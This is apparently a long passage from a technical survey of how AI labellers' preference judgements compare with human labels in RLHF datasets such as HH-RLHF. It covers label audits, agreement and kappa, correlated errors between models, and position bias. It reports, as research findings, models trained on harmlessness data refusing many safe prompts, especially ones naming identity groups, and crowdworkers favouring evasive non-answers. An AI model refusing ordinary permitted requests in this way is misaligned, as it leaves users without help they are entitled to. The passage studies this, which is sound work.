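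When an AI labeller disagrees with a label in this set, the AI may have made a mistake, the worker may have made one, or the two may have applied different standards. The first two can be put into a formula. Suppose the AI picks the better response with probability $a$, the human label is right with probability $h$, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

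$$A = ah + (1-a)(1-h)$$

If the AI labeller is right on 90% of comparisons ($a = 0.90$), the worker is right on 85% ($h = 0.85$), and their errors are independent, they agree 78% of the time. Even a perfect AI labeller would agree with the worker only 85% of the time. If the errors aren't independent, an AI with the same 90% accuracy could agree with the worker 95% of the time, because it might be wrong only on comparisons where the worker was also wrong.

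This formula doesn't apply when the worker and the AI use different standards, because $a$ and $h$ are only defined if there is a single better response. If a worker favours "I can't answer that" and an AI labeller favours a careful explanation, the worker has answered the question Anthropic asked in 2022, and the AI has given the answer Anthropic later wanted from its evaluators. Distinguishing differences in standards from labelling errors requires reading the comparisons themselves, as several audits have done.

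### Reading the preferred responses

Chehbouni and colleagues used 400 conversations to draw up categories, then read a random 10% of the preferred harmlessness responses, about 4,200, and sorted them by what the assistant had done. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the assistant refused for safety reasons or explained the problem. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the assistant had failed, for example by misunderstanding the request or repeating it. The remaining 43.7% were harmful.

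The workers made a relative judgement, and a harmful response can still be less harmful than the alternative, so these figures don't mean that 88% of the labels are wrong. They show that "chosen" often marks the less bad of two bad responses, which is a serious problem for supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses and a smaller one for fitting a reward model. Only one researcher read each response, so the boundaries between categories are uncertain.

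The red-teaming prompts varied as much as the responses. Some concerned violent crime, while one worker asked what the assistant would write with alphabet soup. All of them count equally in the dataset, so matching the human label on the alphabet soup prompt raises a labeller's agreement rate as much as matching it on a prompt about violent crime.

To see what models learn from such data, Chehbouni and colleagues took three older models, chosen because they had no extensive safety training, and trained them with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. GPT-2 Large trained on the helpfulness half alone refused about 0.1% of both safe and unsafe test prompts. When trained on the full set, it refused 61% of unsafe prompts but also 34% of safe ones. It refused 92% of safe prompts containing "African American" but only 20% of those containing "older".

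The refusal figures need some care because the test searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so it could count an apology for not understanding the question as a refusal. The trained models produced many such apologies. Neither response helps a user with a harmless question, though, and the hand-sorted data contain many examples of both.

Removing every comparison whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young", cut GPT-2's refusal rate on safe prompts from 34% to 23%. The rate for another model, Pythia, barely changed, going from 16% to 17%. Associations between particular groups and harmful requests probably explain some but not all of the excess refusals.

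### Relabelling with GPT-4

Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, tried to clean the labels by having GPT-4 choose the better response in each comparison four times. They classed a comparison as "same" if at least three of the four choices matched the human label, and as "opposite" if at least three disagreed with it. They kept both classes as a cleaned dataset, CHH-RLHF, apparently with GPT-4's choice as the new label. They removed two-two splits as "vague", along with empty responses, identical pairs and comparisons whose preferred response was toxic.

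The results for the original test subsets differ widely:

| Test subset | Same | Opposite | Opposite, as a share of the two | Removed as toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, base | 799 | 485 | 38% | 903 |
| Helpfulness, base | 1,706 | 539 | 24% | 18 |
| Helpfulness, rejection sampling | 1,764 | 827 | 32% | 19 |
| Helpfulness, online | 584 | 479 | 45% | 6 |

The toxic comparisons make up 39% of the harmlessness subset, close to the 43.7% of preferred responses that Chehbouni and colleagues judged harmful by hand. The similarity is reassuring because the two methods are so different.

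The "opposite" class is harder to interpret. In the helpfulness data, its share rises from 24% to 45% as the models writing the responses improve. Anthropic's reward model also had more trouble predicting the workers' choices in the subsets where the share is higher. The rise probably reflects close calls on which GPT-4 and the workers preferred different responses, more than a doubling in the workers' carelessness. Liu and colleagues removed only 60 online comparisons as vague, but that doesn't rule out many close calls, because four samples from one model only show whether it is consistent, and a model can consistently prefer one of two equally good responses.

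The prompt also instructed GPT-4 to value helpfulness and harmlessness equally, whereas workers judged one or the other, so some "opposite" labels must come from this difference in criteria. It always listed the human-preferred response first, so any tendency of GPT-4 to favour one position, which order-swap tests measure, would affect the counts.

Liu and colleagues kept 72,652 comparisons in the training data, of which 20,938 (29%) were "opposite". Their original training file had 76,256 comparisons, under half of the public set, and GPT-4 found very few toxic ones. The file probably contained few harmlessness comparisons, so the 29% is best read as a figure for helpfulness.

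Liu and colleagues also trained two models with DPO on the original and the cleaned data, and the cleaned data gave better scores on every test. The scores came from Starling-34B, a reward model from a project that trained on AI feedback. The researchers had checked that its scores tracked human ratings reasonably well, but reported no human comparison of the DPO models.

### Three AI judges on the test split

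In the most detailed audit, *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), Song, Watson and colleagues looked for labels that conflict with those on similar conversations. For each comparison, they found the 15 others with the most similar prompts. They then measured how likely a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, was to choose the human-preferred response, first with no example and then with one of the 15, including its human label, as an example.

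If the examples make the human label much less likely, the label probably breaks a pattern that its neighbours follow. A large rise in likelihood can also be a warning sign, because it usually occurs when the model gave the label a very low probability without the examples. Song and colleagues flagged the extremes in both directions, a total of 450 of the 8,552 test comparisons. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then checked each flagged comparison alongside the neighbour that conflicted with it most and judged whether either label was plainly wrong.

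In one flagged comparison, for example, a user who has had a few drinks asks about driving home, then says, in slurred spelling, that they feel fine. One response suggests a test drive. The other advises against driving if the user feels drunk and suggests a bus or taxi. The human label favours the test drive. Hardly any standard would justify that label, but a worker would produce it if they forgot that the task was to mark the *worse* response.

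Gemini judged 191 labels wrong in total. Song and colleagues then gave the same material to two other models, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Any two of the three models agreed on 60% to 68% of the pairs they reviewed, and all three agreed on 48%. At least two models judged 118 labels wrong, and all three judged 38 wrong.

The 48% agreement is even less impressive compared with chance. Gemini reported an error in 38% of the pairs, Llama in 35% and Claude in 25%. If they had answered independently at those rates, all three would still have agreed on about a third of the pairs. Song and colleagues think the models differ mainly in how readily they call a label wrong. If so, the number of errors found depends heavily on which model is used.

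The figure of 191 is not an estimate of all the errors in the test split. When Gemini reviewed randomly chosen comparisons, it faulted 18.4% of the labels, which would amount to nearly 1,600 across the split. In a random sample of the training data, it faulted 14.9%. Gemini was told to ignore toss-ups, whereas GPT-4 had to choose unless both responses were harmful, which may be why Gemini's rate is so much lower than the 29% of "opposite" labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels are noisy. These estimates are too far apart to say with confidence how many labels in HH-RLHF are wrong.

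### Using AI models to correct human labels

Using AI models to audit labels is partly circular when the purpose is to find out how well AI models label. CHH-RLHF is the clearest case. On the mixed test set, GPT-4's choice matched the human label in 72% of the comparisons that Liu and colleagues kept. If GPT-4's choices replace the human labels, GPT-4 will score close to 100% on the same comparisons without judging any better. Models trained on GPT-4's preferences would probably score higher too.

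Song and colleagues' evidence has a subtler version of this problem. They report that three models chose against the human label in 73% to 83% of the errors Gemini confirmed, compared with about 37% across the whole test split. But the flagged comparisons were selected partly because a model had found their human labels unlikely. Even where Gemini cleared the label, the three models disagreed with it 53% to 61% of the time. For Qwen3.5-27B, the 83% should therefore be compared with 53%, rather than with the 35% across the whole split. Gemini's verdicts seem to add information, but less than the comparison with the whole split suggests.

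Adding more judges can't remove preferences that all of them share, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. The judges also saw which response the human had preferred. Their instructions ranked harmlessness above helpfulness, a ranking that neither the workers nor GPT-4 had used. The judges could therefore mark a label wrong even if it was correct under the worker's instructions.

The least circular test is whether correcting the training labels helps a model predict unaltered human labels. Song and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with DPO on the original data and on a repaired version, in which they reversed 2,890 labels and deleted 974 comparisons where Gemini had faulted both labels under review. On the unaltered test split, accuracy was 68.45% with the original data, and 68.55% and 68.96% in two runs with the repaired data. Both gains are very small. On test labels that Gemini had reversed,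 the larger of the reported gains was 3.5 percentage points, but that is only five of 142 comparisons, and they were scored against Gemini's own answers.

Song and colleagues found more persuasive evidence by training a model on all the original data. The model's rankings matched only 41% of the labels that Gemini had called wrong, compared with 71% of those in a clean sample, even though it had trained on both. If the disputed labels had reflected a consistent human taste that AI judges don't share, the model should have been able to learn them. Its earlier training may also have made some of them harder to learn, so this doesn't prove that Gemini was right in every case.

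New human labels would be better evidence, but Song and colleagues collected none. Several people could relabel the 450 flagged comparisons under the original instructions, with the responses in random order and the old labels and AI verdicts hidden. They would also need to relabel a random sample of unflagged comparisons, because an AI judge will overlook any mistake it shares with the crowdworkers.

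## Agreement studies: how often AI labels match human labels

Researchers who compare AI labels with human ones usually round any soft labels to plain choices and report the agreement rate $A$, the share of comparisons on which both choose the same response. A labeller that guesses at random will match about half of the human labels, so labels with 50% agreement carry no information about the human ones. Labels with 30% agreement do, because reversing them all would raise agreement to 70%.

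### When to correct for chance

The 50% chance level holds only if neither side has a head start. Suppose people prefer a new policy's response to an old policy's in 90% of comparisons. A labeller that always picks the new policy, without reading anything, then agrees with them 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, removes this kind of agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_c}{1 - A_c}$$

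Here $A_c$ is the agreement the two labellers would reach by chance, given how often each picks each side. In the example, $A_c$ is also 0.9, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

If the researcher shuffles the responses and each labeller picks the first one about half the time, $A_c$ is 0.5 and kappa is $2A - 1$. An agreement rate of 78% then always gives a kappa of 0.56, so the correction adds no information. The correction matters when one answer is much more common than the other. *MME-Safety* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, reports a typical case. GPT-4o's labels for whether a response was relevant closely matched those of human annotators, but kappa was only 0.63 because most of the responses were relevant.

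Two labellers with almost the same agreement rate can have very different kappas. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three experts judged each of 100 comparisons involving a newly trained model. GPT-5-Thinking matched the experts' majority vote 75.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44, and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched it 73.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.27. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced 56% agreement for GPT-5-Thinking and 64% for Gemini. Gemini probably picked the generally favoured side more often, so it could match the experts' vote without distinguishing well between individual cases.

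### Google's agreement rates

Lee and colleagues measured agreement on 3,000 to 4,000 comparisons for each of their three tasks. The summary comparisons came from OpenAI's dataset, and the helpfulness and harmlessness ones from the "base" subsets of HH-RLHF. These are PaLM 2 Large's agreement rates under the main prompts:

| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instructions | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
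| Short, with two examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | **72.1%** |
| Short, with chain of thought | 77.5% | **69.1%** | 70.6% |
| Long instructions | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Long, with two examples | 76.3% | 67.3% | 71.6% |
| Long, with chain of thought | **78.0%** | 67.8% | 70.1% |

The choice of prompt had little effect on agreement. Detailed instructions raised it by 1.3 points for summaries and 0.7 for harmlessness, and lowered it by 0.2 for helpfulness. Chain of thought added 1.2 to 1.4 points on every task with short instructions, but less than a point with long ones. With about 3,500 comparisons, the standard error of each rate is roughly 0.7 points, so the smaller differences could easily be noise. The best figure in each column is also slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the best prompt using the same comparisons they used to report its score.

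Worked examples raised agreement on harmlessness but lowered it on the other two tasks, and eight examples cut the rate on summaries to 69.8%. Lee and colleagues checked that the longer prompts fitted into the model's context. They also repeated the one-example test for summaries ten times with different random examples, and it never beat the prompt without examples. They suggest that the model could already do the task and that the examples were a distraction. Agreement on harmlessness may have risen because an example makes it obvious that the question in that prompt is reversed.

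Repeated sampling, as described earlier, lowered agreement on summaries, and four samples did about as badly as sixteen.

The labelling model's size affected agreement with human labels far more than anything in the prompt. The smallest PaLM 2 model agreed with people on 62.7% of summary comparisons, the next size up on 73.8%, and the largest on 78.0%. The smallest model also had a strong position bias, which probably explains part of its low score.

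The 78% for summaries isn't directly comparable with the 69% and 72% for the other two tasks. OpenAI's labellers had marked their confidence on a nine-point scale, and Lee and colleagues kept only the comparisons scored 1, 2, 8 or 9, where the labeller strongly preferred one summary. They didn't filter the HH-RLHF comparisons this way. Labellers tend to have strong preferences when the difference in quality is obvious, so some of the six-to-nine-point gap must come from the filter.

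### A test with intended answers

For *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic researchers tested their labellers on 438 comparisons that they had written and ranked themselves. Of these, 221 came from an older set. Models could by then pick the better response in well over 90% of that set, so the researchers wrote 217 harder comparisons. Most of the new ones concern subtle harms, and in some, an evasive answer ranks below one that is both harmless and helpful.

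Chain of thought improved the scores of the larger models considerably. Bai and colleagues compared the labellers with preference models (Anthropic's name for reward models) trained on several hundred thousand human labels. The largest labeller they tested had 52 billion parameters, and they concluded from the trend that larger ones would be competitive with these preference models.

This test measures how well a model recognises the response that Anthropic's researchers intended to be better. Predicting a crowdworker's choice is a different task, because crowdworkers often had to choose between two samples of about the same quality, whereas the researchers wrote each pair to have a better response. The two groups also had different standards, since the crowdworkers who labelled HH-RLHF for harmlessness tended to reward evasive answers.

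People scored a mean of 75% on the older set of this test, a figure Bai and colleagues quoted in April 2022 from another research group, while Anthropic's own preference model scored 86%. So a model can be better than typical people at finding the intended answer and still often disagree with the labels they give. Anthropic used the test to decide whether AI labels could reflect its intentions, which was sensible, but the test doesn't measure how often AI and human labels agree on ordinary comparisons.

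### How often people agree with one another

For summaries, Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, with standard errors of 2 and 4 points. Both rates exclude comparisons on which either person was indifferent and cover only pairs of summaries from a single model. Across the whole training set, labellers agreed with one another 72% of the time.

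Agreement between labellers and researchers varied around these averages, from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best labellers on the easiest ones. Researchers who had discussed the comparisons agreed about 95% of the time. Some of that agreement may come from one person giving way to another, but the high rate suggests that much of the disagreement came from things one of them had overlooked, and less from fixed differences in taste.

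Lee and colleagues compared their 78% with the human range of 73% to 77% and concluded that the AI labeller was doing well in absolute terms. This is unfair to the human labellers, because Google's confidence filter kept only the clearer comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues set a confidence threshold for each labeller, above which they expected 80% agreement with researchers. On comparisons as clear as the ones Google kept, 80% is therefore a better guess at the human rate, and an AI labeller at 78% is about level with a person or slightly behind.

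For HH-RLHF, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on 63% of about 320 comparisons, which Bai and colleagues called poor beside similar projects. The standard error is 2.7 points, and the researchers suspected that the sample was unrepresentative because their preference model also predicted the crowdworkers' choices less accurately on it than on the full test set. The largest preference model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it was trained only on crowdworkers' labels. Training on many noisy labels seems to have averaged out some of the noise.

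Researchers also need to check whether AI labels are being compared with one person's labels or with a majority vote. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), models agreed with the annotators more often than the annotators agreed with one another, but the models were compared with a majority vote, which is less noisy than one person's answer. If people match the consensus 85% of the time and err independently, two of them agree on 75% of pairs, but one of them agrees with the majority vote of three others on 81%. An AI labeller as accurate as a person would therefore appear to beat people by six percentage points.

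### The highest score a labeller could get

Errors in the human labels limit even a perfect labeller's agreement rate, and the rate at which people agree with each other gives an estimate of that limit. Suppose that each comparison has a consensus answer, the one that most careful raters would give, and that any one person gives it with probability $q$. Two people who err independently agree when both give the consensus answer or neither does:

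$$A_{hh} = q^2 + (1-q)^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{1+\sqrt{2A_{hh}-1}}{2}$$

If two human labellers make independent errors at the same rate and agree 75% of the time, each gives the consensus answer with probability $q = (1 + \sqrt{0.5})/2 \approx 0.85$. A labeller that always gives the consensus answer would therefore agree with either of them about 85% of the time, and no labeller whose errors are independent of theirs could be expected to agree more often.

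Rearranging the agreement formula from the discussion of HH-RLHF, with $q$ as the human accuracy, turns an observed agreement rate $A$ into the rate $a$ at which the AI labeller matches the consensus:

$$a = \frac{A-(1-q)}{2q-1}$$

With $A = 0.78$ and $q = 0.854$, this gives $a = 0.634/0.707 = 0.90$. An AI labeller that scores 78% would match the consensus about 90% of the time, compared with 85% for a typical person. The conclusion is sensitive to the human rate, though:

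| Two people agree | One person matches the consensus | An AI labeller scoring 78% matches the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 84% | 91% |
| 75% | 85% | 90% |
| 77% | 87% | 88% |
| 80% | 89% | 86% |

PaLM 2 was better than a person at labelling summaries according to the rates Google quoted, but worse if the human rate is taken as 80%, which fits the filtered comparisons better. These human rates differ by a few points, which is well within the margin of error.

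These calculations also show that matching a typical person is a much lower standard than matching the consensus. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026), a study of ratings on a scale, sets out the same two benchmarks for correlations: the correlation between a typical rater and the consensus of the others, and the correlation an ideal model would achieve by recovering the true average exactly.

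People sometimes mistake the 63% agreement between researchers and crowdworkers on HH-RLHF for a ceiling on agreement with human labels. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026), for example, treats it as a ceiling of human consistency. If researchers and crowdworkers were equally reliable and erred independently, each would match the consensus 75% of the time, and that would be the ceiling. PaLM 2's rates of 69% and 72% are well above 63%. Under the same assumptions, they would correspond to matching the consensus 87% and 93% of the time. Those two figures are very rough, because the 63% comes from a small sample that mixed both tasks and included harder comparisons than Google's.

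### Are the errors independent?

The ceiling calculation needs two kinds of independence, between one person's errors and another's, and between people's errors and the AI labeller's.

A result from Stiennon and colleagues can be used to test whether human labellers share errors. Where three labellers had judged the same comparison, taking their majority vote raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If two labellers agree 72% of the time and err independently, each matches the consensus 83% of the time and a majority of three matches it 92% of the time. The majority should then agree with a researcher on 78% of comparisons. This is very close to the observed 77%, so the labellers can't have shared many errors that the researchers didn't also make. The test can't detect errors that both groups shared, which matters here because the researchers had trained the labellers and kept the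 ones who agreed with them.

The assumption that the AI labeller is independent of people is harder to defend. A model trained on human text and human ratings can learn the annotators' habits, such as the preference for copied sentences described earlier, along with their good judgement. A reward model trained directly on human labels is the extreme case. Google's reached 76.0% on the helpfulness comparisons, slightly above the 75% ceiling calculated for HH-RLHF. Uncertainty in the 63% figure alone could explain the excess, but learning the crowdworkers' habits would also produce it.

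Very little sharing is enough to change the conclusion. Take an AI labeller that matches the consensus exactly as often as a person does, 85% of the time. If its errors had a correlation of $\rho$ with a person's, their agreement rate would be

$$0.75 + 2\rho\, q(1-q) = 0.75 + 0.25\rho.$$

A score of 78% fits a labeller that is right 90% of the time and whose errors are independent of people's. It fits equally well a labeller that is no more accurate than the average person, if its errors have a correlation of just 0.12 with people's. PaLM 2 was not trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, which makes it less likely to share many of people's errors, but it had learned from human-written text and instructions.

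Researchers could avoid the assumption by collecting, say, seven human labels for each of a few hundred comparisons and checking the AI labeller against the majority. This would cost far less than relabelling a training set, but any bias shared by most people would still count as correct.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Language models have improved a lot since PaLM 2, but their agreement with human preference labels has barely changed. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) tested three models from late 2025 on 27,734 comparisons from three public datasets. They removed prompts with an objectively correct answer, which left requests for opinions, advice and creative writing. GPT-5.1 agreed with people 70.0% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 68.0% and Gemini 3 Flash 70.5%. Each model agreed with the other two about 82% of the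 time.

Two models agree on 82% of comparisons and a model and a person on 70%, either because the models share a taste that people don't have or because human labels are noisy. Both rates would result if the models erred independently and matched the consensus 90% of the time, while each human label matched it 75% of the time. They would also result if human labels matched the consensus 85% of the time and the models about 79%, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 between the models' errors. The agreement rates therefore can't show which labels are better, since models would be more accurate in the first case and people in the second.

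Direct measurements of shared errors point towards the second account. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested models against reference labels on RewardBench, a benchmark that includes factual questions, mathematics and instruction following, and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons. The errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56 on RewardBench and 0.60 on PKU-SafeRLHF. On RewardBench, all three models made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company.

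Wrong reference labels can inflate these correlations, however, because two models that both judge a mislabelled comparison correctly are both marked wrong. The effect is strong when the models are accurate. If 4% of the labels were wrong, two models that each truly erred 5% of the time, independently, would appear to be 91% accurate with an error correlation of 0.40. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of labels at random and found that the correlation hardly changed, but they ran this check on ten weaker judges that were wrong more than a third of the time, and a few bad labels make little difference at that error rate.

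Better evidence comes from questions whose answers are known. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used one model's answers to grade other models. Each grader gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and the inflation was worst for models from the same company. This matters for training because the AI labeller and the model being trained often come from the same developer. The study doesn't show how much models agree on matters of taste. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that AI judges agreed with each other more than with human labels. The possible reasons it lists include shared training, an overly literal reading of the criteria and disagreement among the raters, but its data couldn't separate them.

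Whatever the cause, several models that agree shouldn't count as several independent witnesses. For $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation $\bar\rho$, Hossain and colleagues use the effective number

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}.$$

Ten judges built from five small open-weight models had an average correlation of 0.21 with one another, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The three leading models were equivalent to 1.4. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the majority vote of these three models matched the reference label 68% of the time, below their average individual rate of 71%.

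The same experiments help to explain why agreement has stalled. These are the average rates at which each group's individual models matched the reference labels:

| Models | RewardBench | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models of up to 9 billion parameters | 66% | 65% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 65% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 71% |

The strongest models beat the small ones by 26 points on RewardBench but by only six on the safety comparisons, where the Gemini models didn't beat the small ones at all. Greater ability raises agreement much more when the better response is a matter of fact than when it depends on the rater's judgement. One likely reason is that labels based on judgement are noisier, which limits how high agreement can go. Differences in standards would have the same effect.

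HH-RLHF fits this pattern. The three models in the 2026 label audit described earlier matched the human label on about 63% of its test comparisons, no better than PaLM 2 did on its easier sample in 2023. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) found higher agreement in a small check with new labels. Two of the paper's authors compared a small policy's responses with reference responses for 200 HH-RLHF test prompts. They agreed with each other 78.0% of the time, and GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap model, agreed with them 75.5% and 75.0% of the time. Kappa was 0.53 between the two people and 0.45 between the model and each of them. With 200 comparisons the standard error is about three points, so the model's agreement with each person was statistically indistinguishable from their agreement with each other. GPT-5-nano had an advantage because the two people worked together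 and judged by similar standards, unlike the crowdworkers of 2022.

Smaller models did much worse in the tests by Galatolo and Beloucif. Five models with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters agreed with the HH-RLHF labels 47% to 51% of the time, which is about chance, and the smallest model did no better after its prompt was automatically optimised. The largest, Qwen 3 14B, scored 90% on the Nectar dataset and 71% on UltraFeedback, but GPT-4 supplied the labels for both, so those scores measure how well the model predicts another AI model's labels.

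The result for the 14-billion-parameter model is hard to reconcile with the others. It scored 47% on comparisons where PaLM 2 reached about 70% three years earlier. A simple classifier trained on models' internal activations with 500 human labels reached 57% to 62%, which suggests the activations contained relevant information that the labelling prompt didn't extract. Using one rubric for a dataset with two conflicting goals may have contributed, since a labeller that looks for helpfulness will get many harmlessness comparisons wrong. The result suggests that a small labeller can fail completely on subjective comparisons, so a developer should measure its agreement on a human-labelled sample before using it.

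The lowest agreement rate came from a large model. Wedgwood and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 judge 10,418 pairs of Reddit answers about academic life and legal problems, and it agreed with Reddit's users only about 30% of the time, much less often than random guessing would have. Some of this reflects a real difference in preferences, because the users tended to like short, informal replies about academia while GPT-5.1 preferred long, formal ones. But when a model agrees with people 70% of the time on one dataset and 30% on another, researchers should also check that the labels weren't reversed by accident.

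### Where the disagreements fall

Two AI labellers can each agree with human labels on 78% of comparisons and still often disagree with each other. If the 22% of comparisons where one differs from the human labels do not overlap with the other's 22%, the two labellers disagree on 44% of the dataset, and models trained on their labels could learn quite different things.

Disagreements between AI and human labels usually cluster in the difficult comparisons. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had a general-purpose model label HH-RLHF and OpenAI's summary data, then trained a reward model on those labels. They sorted the comparisons by how much higher the reward model scored the response the AI chose than the other response. Where the gap was large, the AI label nearly always matched the human one. Agreement fell as the gap narrowed, and was lowest where the reward model scored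 the other response higher. Xu and colleagues treat the human label as correct, but people also disagree with each other most on difficult comparisons, so some of the decline must come from errors in the human labels.

An overall agreement rate depends heavily on the share of comparisons that are easy. If a labeller agrees with people on 90% of easy pairs and 60% of hard ones, its rate is 81% on a sample with 70% easy pairs and 69% on a sample with 30%. As a model improves during training, its responses become closer in quality and harder to compare, so a rate measured on its early outputs is likely to be too high for its later ones.

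Disagreements can also lean in one direction, and a reward model learns systematic errors of this kind. In the drug discovery study, Gemini 3.1 Pro differed from the annotators' majority vote on completeness in seven of 30 questions, and was stricter in all seven. On structural clarity, it tended to be more generous than the annotators. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* reports that three AI judges were stricter than experts about what counts as satisfying a rubric item. When the experts found that a response failed an item, the judges agreed 89% to 98% of the time.

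## Order-swap tests: position bias and what shuffling corrects

An AI labeller has a position bias if it tends to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. This bias can raise or lower an agreement rate by many points and distort the labels that a developer trains on. Researchers usually check for it with a swap test, in which they show the labeller the same pair twice, reversing the order of the responses the second time.

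### What a swap test measures

If the labeller prefers the same response in both orders, its choice was based on the text. If it picks the same position both times, the order decided the label.

Let $f$ be the share of pairs on which the labeller picks the first position in both orders, and $s$ the share on which it picks the second position in both orders. The sum $f+s$ is the share of pairs whose label changed when the order was swapped, and the difference $f-s$ measures how far the labeller leans towards the first position. If a labeller tossed a coin for every answer, $f$ and $s$ would both be 25%, so the sum would be 50% even though the labeller favoured neither position. Researchers often report only the sum, which mixes position bias with inconsistency.

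The lean also shows up in experiments without a swap. A pair with consistent answers contributes one choice of each position, so across both orders the labeller picks the first position with frequency

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{f-s}{2}.$$

A researcher who shows each pair only once, in random order, can therefore estimate the lean from how often the labeller picks the first position, but can't recover $f$ and $s$ separately.

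An ordinary swap test can't distinguish position bias from a preference for an option's letter or number, because the first response usually carries the label "1" or "(A)" in both orders. To tell the two apart, a researcher can leave the responses where they are and exchange the labels, so that the prompt lists Response 2 before Response 1. The distinction matters little for cleaning up a dataset, because swapping the responses cancels both effects.

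A labeller that scores a single response from 1 to 5, rather than comparing two, may favour whichever score the rubric lists first or last.

### Swap tests on PaLM 2 and Llama 2

Lee and colleagues ran a swap test on the summary task, using the long instructions with chain of thought. The largest PaLM 2 model picked the same position both times in 18% of pairs, the middle-sized one in 21% and the smallest in 56%. In those pairs, the largest model picked the summary shown first 94% of the time, while the middle-sized model picked the one shown second 91% of the time and the smallest did so 99% of the time.

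Bao and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama 2 chat models, using new responses to HH-RLHF prompts. The table gives their results for labellers that did not first write their own reference answer. The Llama 2 figures appear to be shares of the pairs with readable verdicts.

| Labeller | Task | First position both times | Second position both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2, largest | Summaries | 16.9% | 1.1% |
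| PaLM 2, middle | Summaries | 1.9% | 19.1% |
| PaLM 2, smallest | Summaries | 0.6% | 55.4% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | Helpfulness | 37.3% | 9.5% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | Helpfulness | 51.2% | 8.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | Helpfulness | 82.3% | 4.3% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | Harmlessness | 18.6% | 18.8% |

The smaller models did worse in both families. Lee and colleagues suggest that more capable models judge the content of responses more faithfully and are less affected by position.

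The last row shows why the sum and the difference should be read separately. On harmlessness, the order of the responses decided 37% of the largest Llama 2 model's labels, but the model favoured neither position overall. When it wrote its own answer first and used it as a reference, it became more consistent, with order deciding 28% of its labels, but it now favoured the first response by 19.2% to 8.8%.

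### Why HH-RLHF comparisons need shuffling

The simplest labelling script for HH-RLHF puts the "chosen" text first in the prompt and the "rejected" text second, so a labeller that always printed "1", meaning the first text is better, would agree with the human labels on 100% of the comparisons.

A real labeller gains or loses less, and swap-test figures show how much. Let $c$ be the share of pairs on which the labeller is consistent and agrees with the human label. Its agreement rate depends on where the chosen response stands:

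$$A_{\text{first}} = c + f, \qquad A_{\text{second}} = c + s, \qquad A_{\text{shuffled}} = c + \frac{f+s}{2}.$$

For the largest PaLM 2 model, $f$ is 16.9% and $s$ is 1.1%. Shuffling adds 9.0 points to $c$, and always putting the chosen response first adds 16.9, so measured agreement would be 7.9 points too high. If the shuffled rate were 78%, the model would score 86% with the chosen response always first and 70% with it always second. (Google's 78% came from averaging both orders, so it only approximates a shuffled rate, and the swap test covered summaries, not HH-RLHF.)

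The same arithmetic is much more worrying for the smallest model. If its shuffled rate were the 62.7% that Google measured, it would score 35% with the chosen response always first and 90% with it always second. A developer who saw only the 90% would think it was the best labeller in the study.

The GPT-4 relabelling of HH-RLHF always put the chosen response first. Asking GPT-4 four times could not correct any position bias, because the same bias would affect every call. The count of "opposite" labels would be too low if GPT-4 favoured the first response and too high if it favoured the second.

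A fixed order can also damage training, although less directly. A reward model scores each response on its own, without information about the order, so it can learn a position bias only through features of the text that correlate with position. Suppose a developer compares an old policy with a new one and always lists the old policy's response first. If the two are equally good and the labeller is the largest PaLM 2 model, position alone makes the old policy win 57.9% of the comparisons. The old policy's distinctive style then gets a reward about 0.32 higher than it should, and reinforcement learning pushes the new policy back towards that style.

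### Moving the chosen response from first to second

He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, measured how response order affects agreement with human labels. They had eight open-weight models label 1,000 comparisons from OpenAI's summary data and 1,000 from each half of HH-RLHF, once with the human-chosen response first and once with it second. Average agreement was 63.0% when the human-chosen response came first and 69.3% when it came second.

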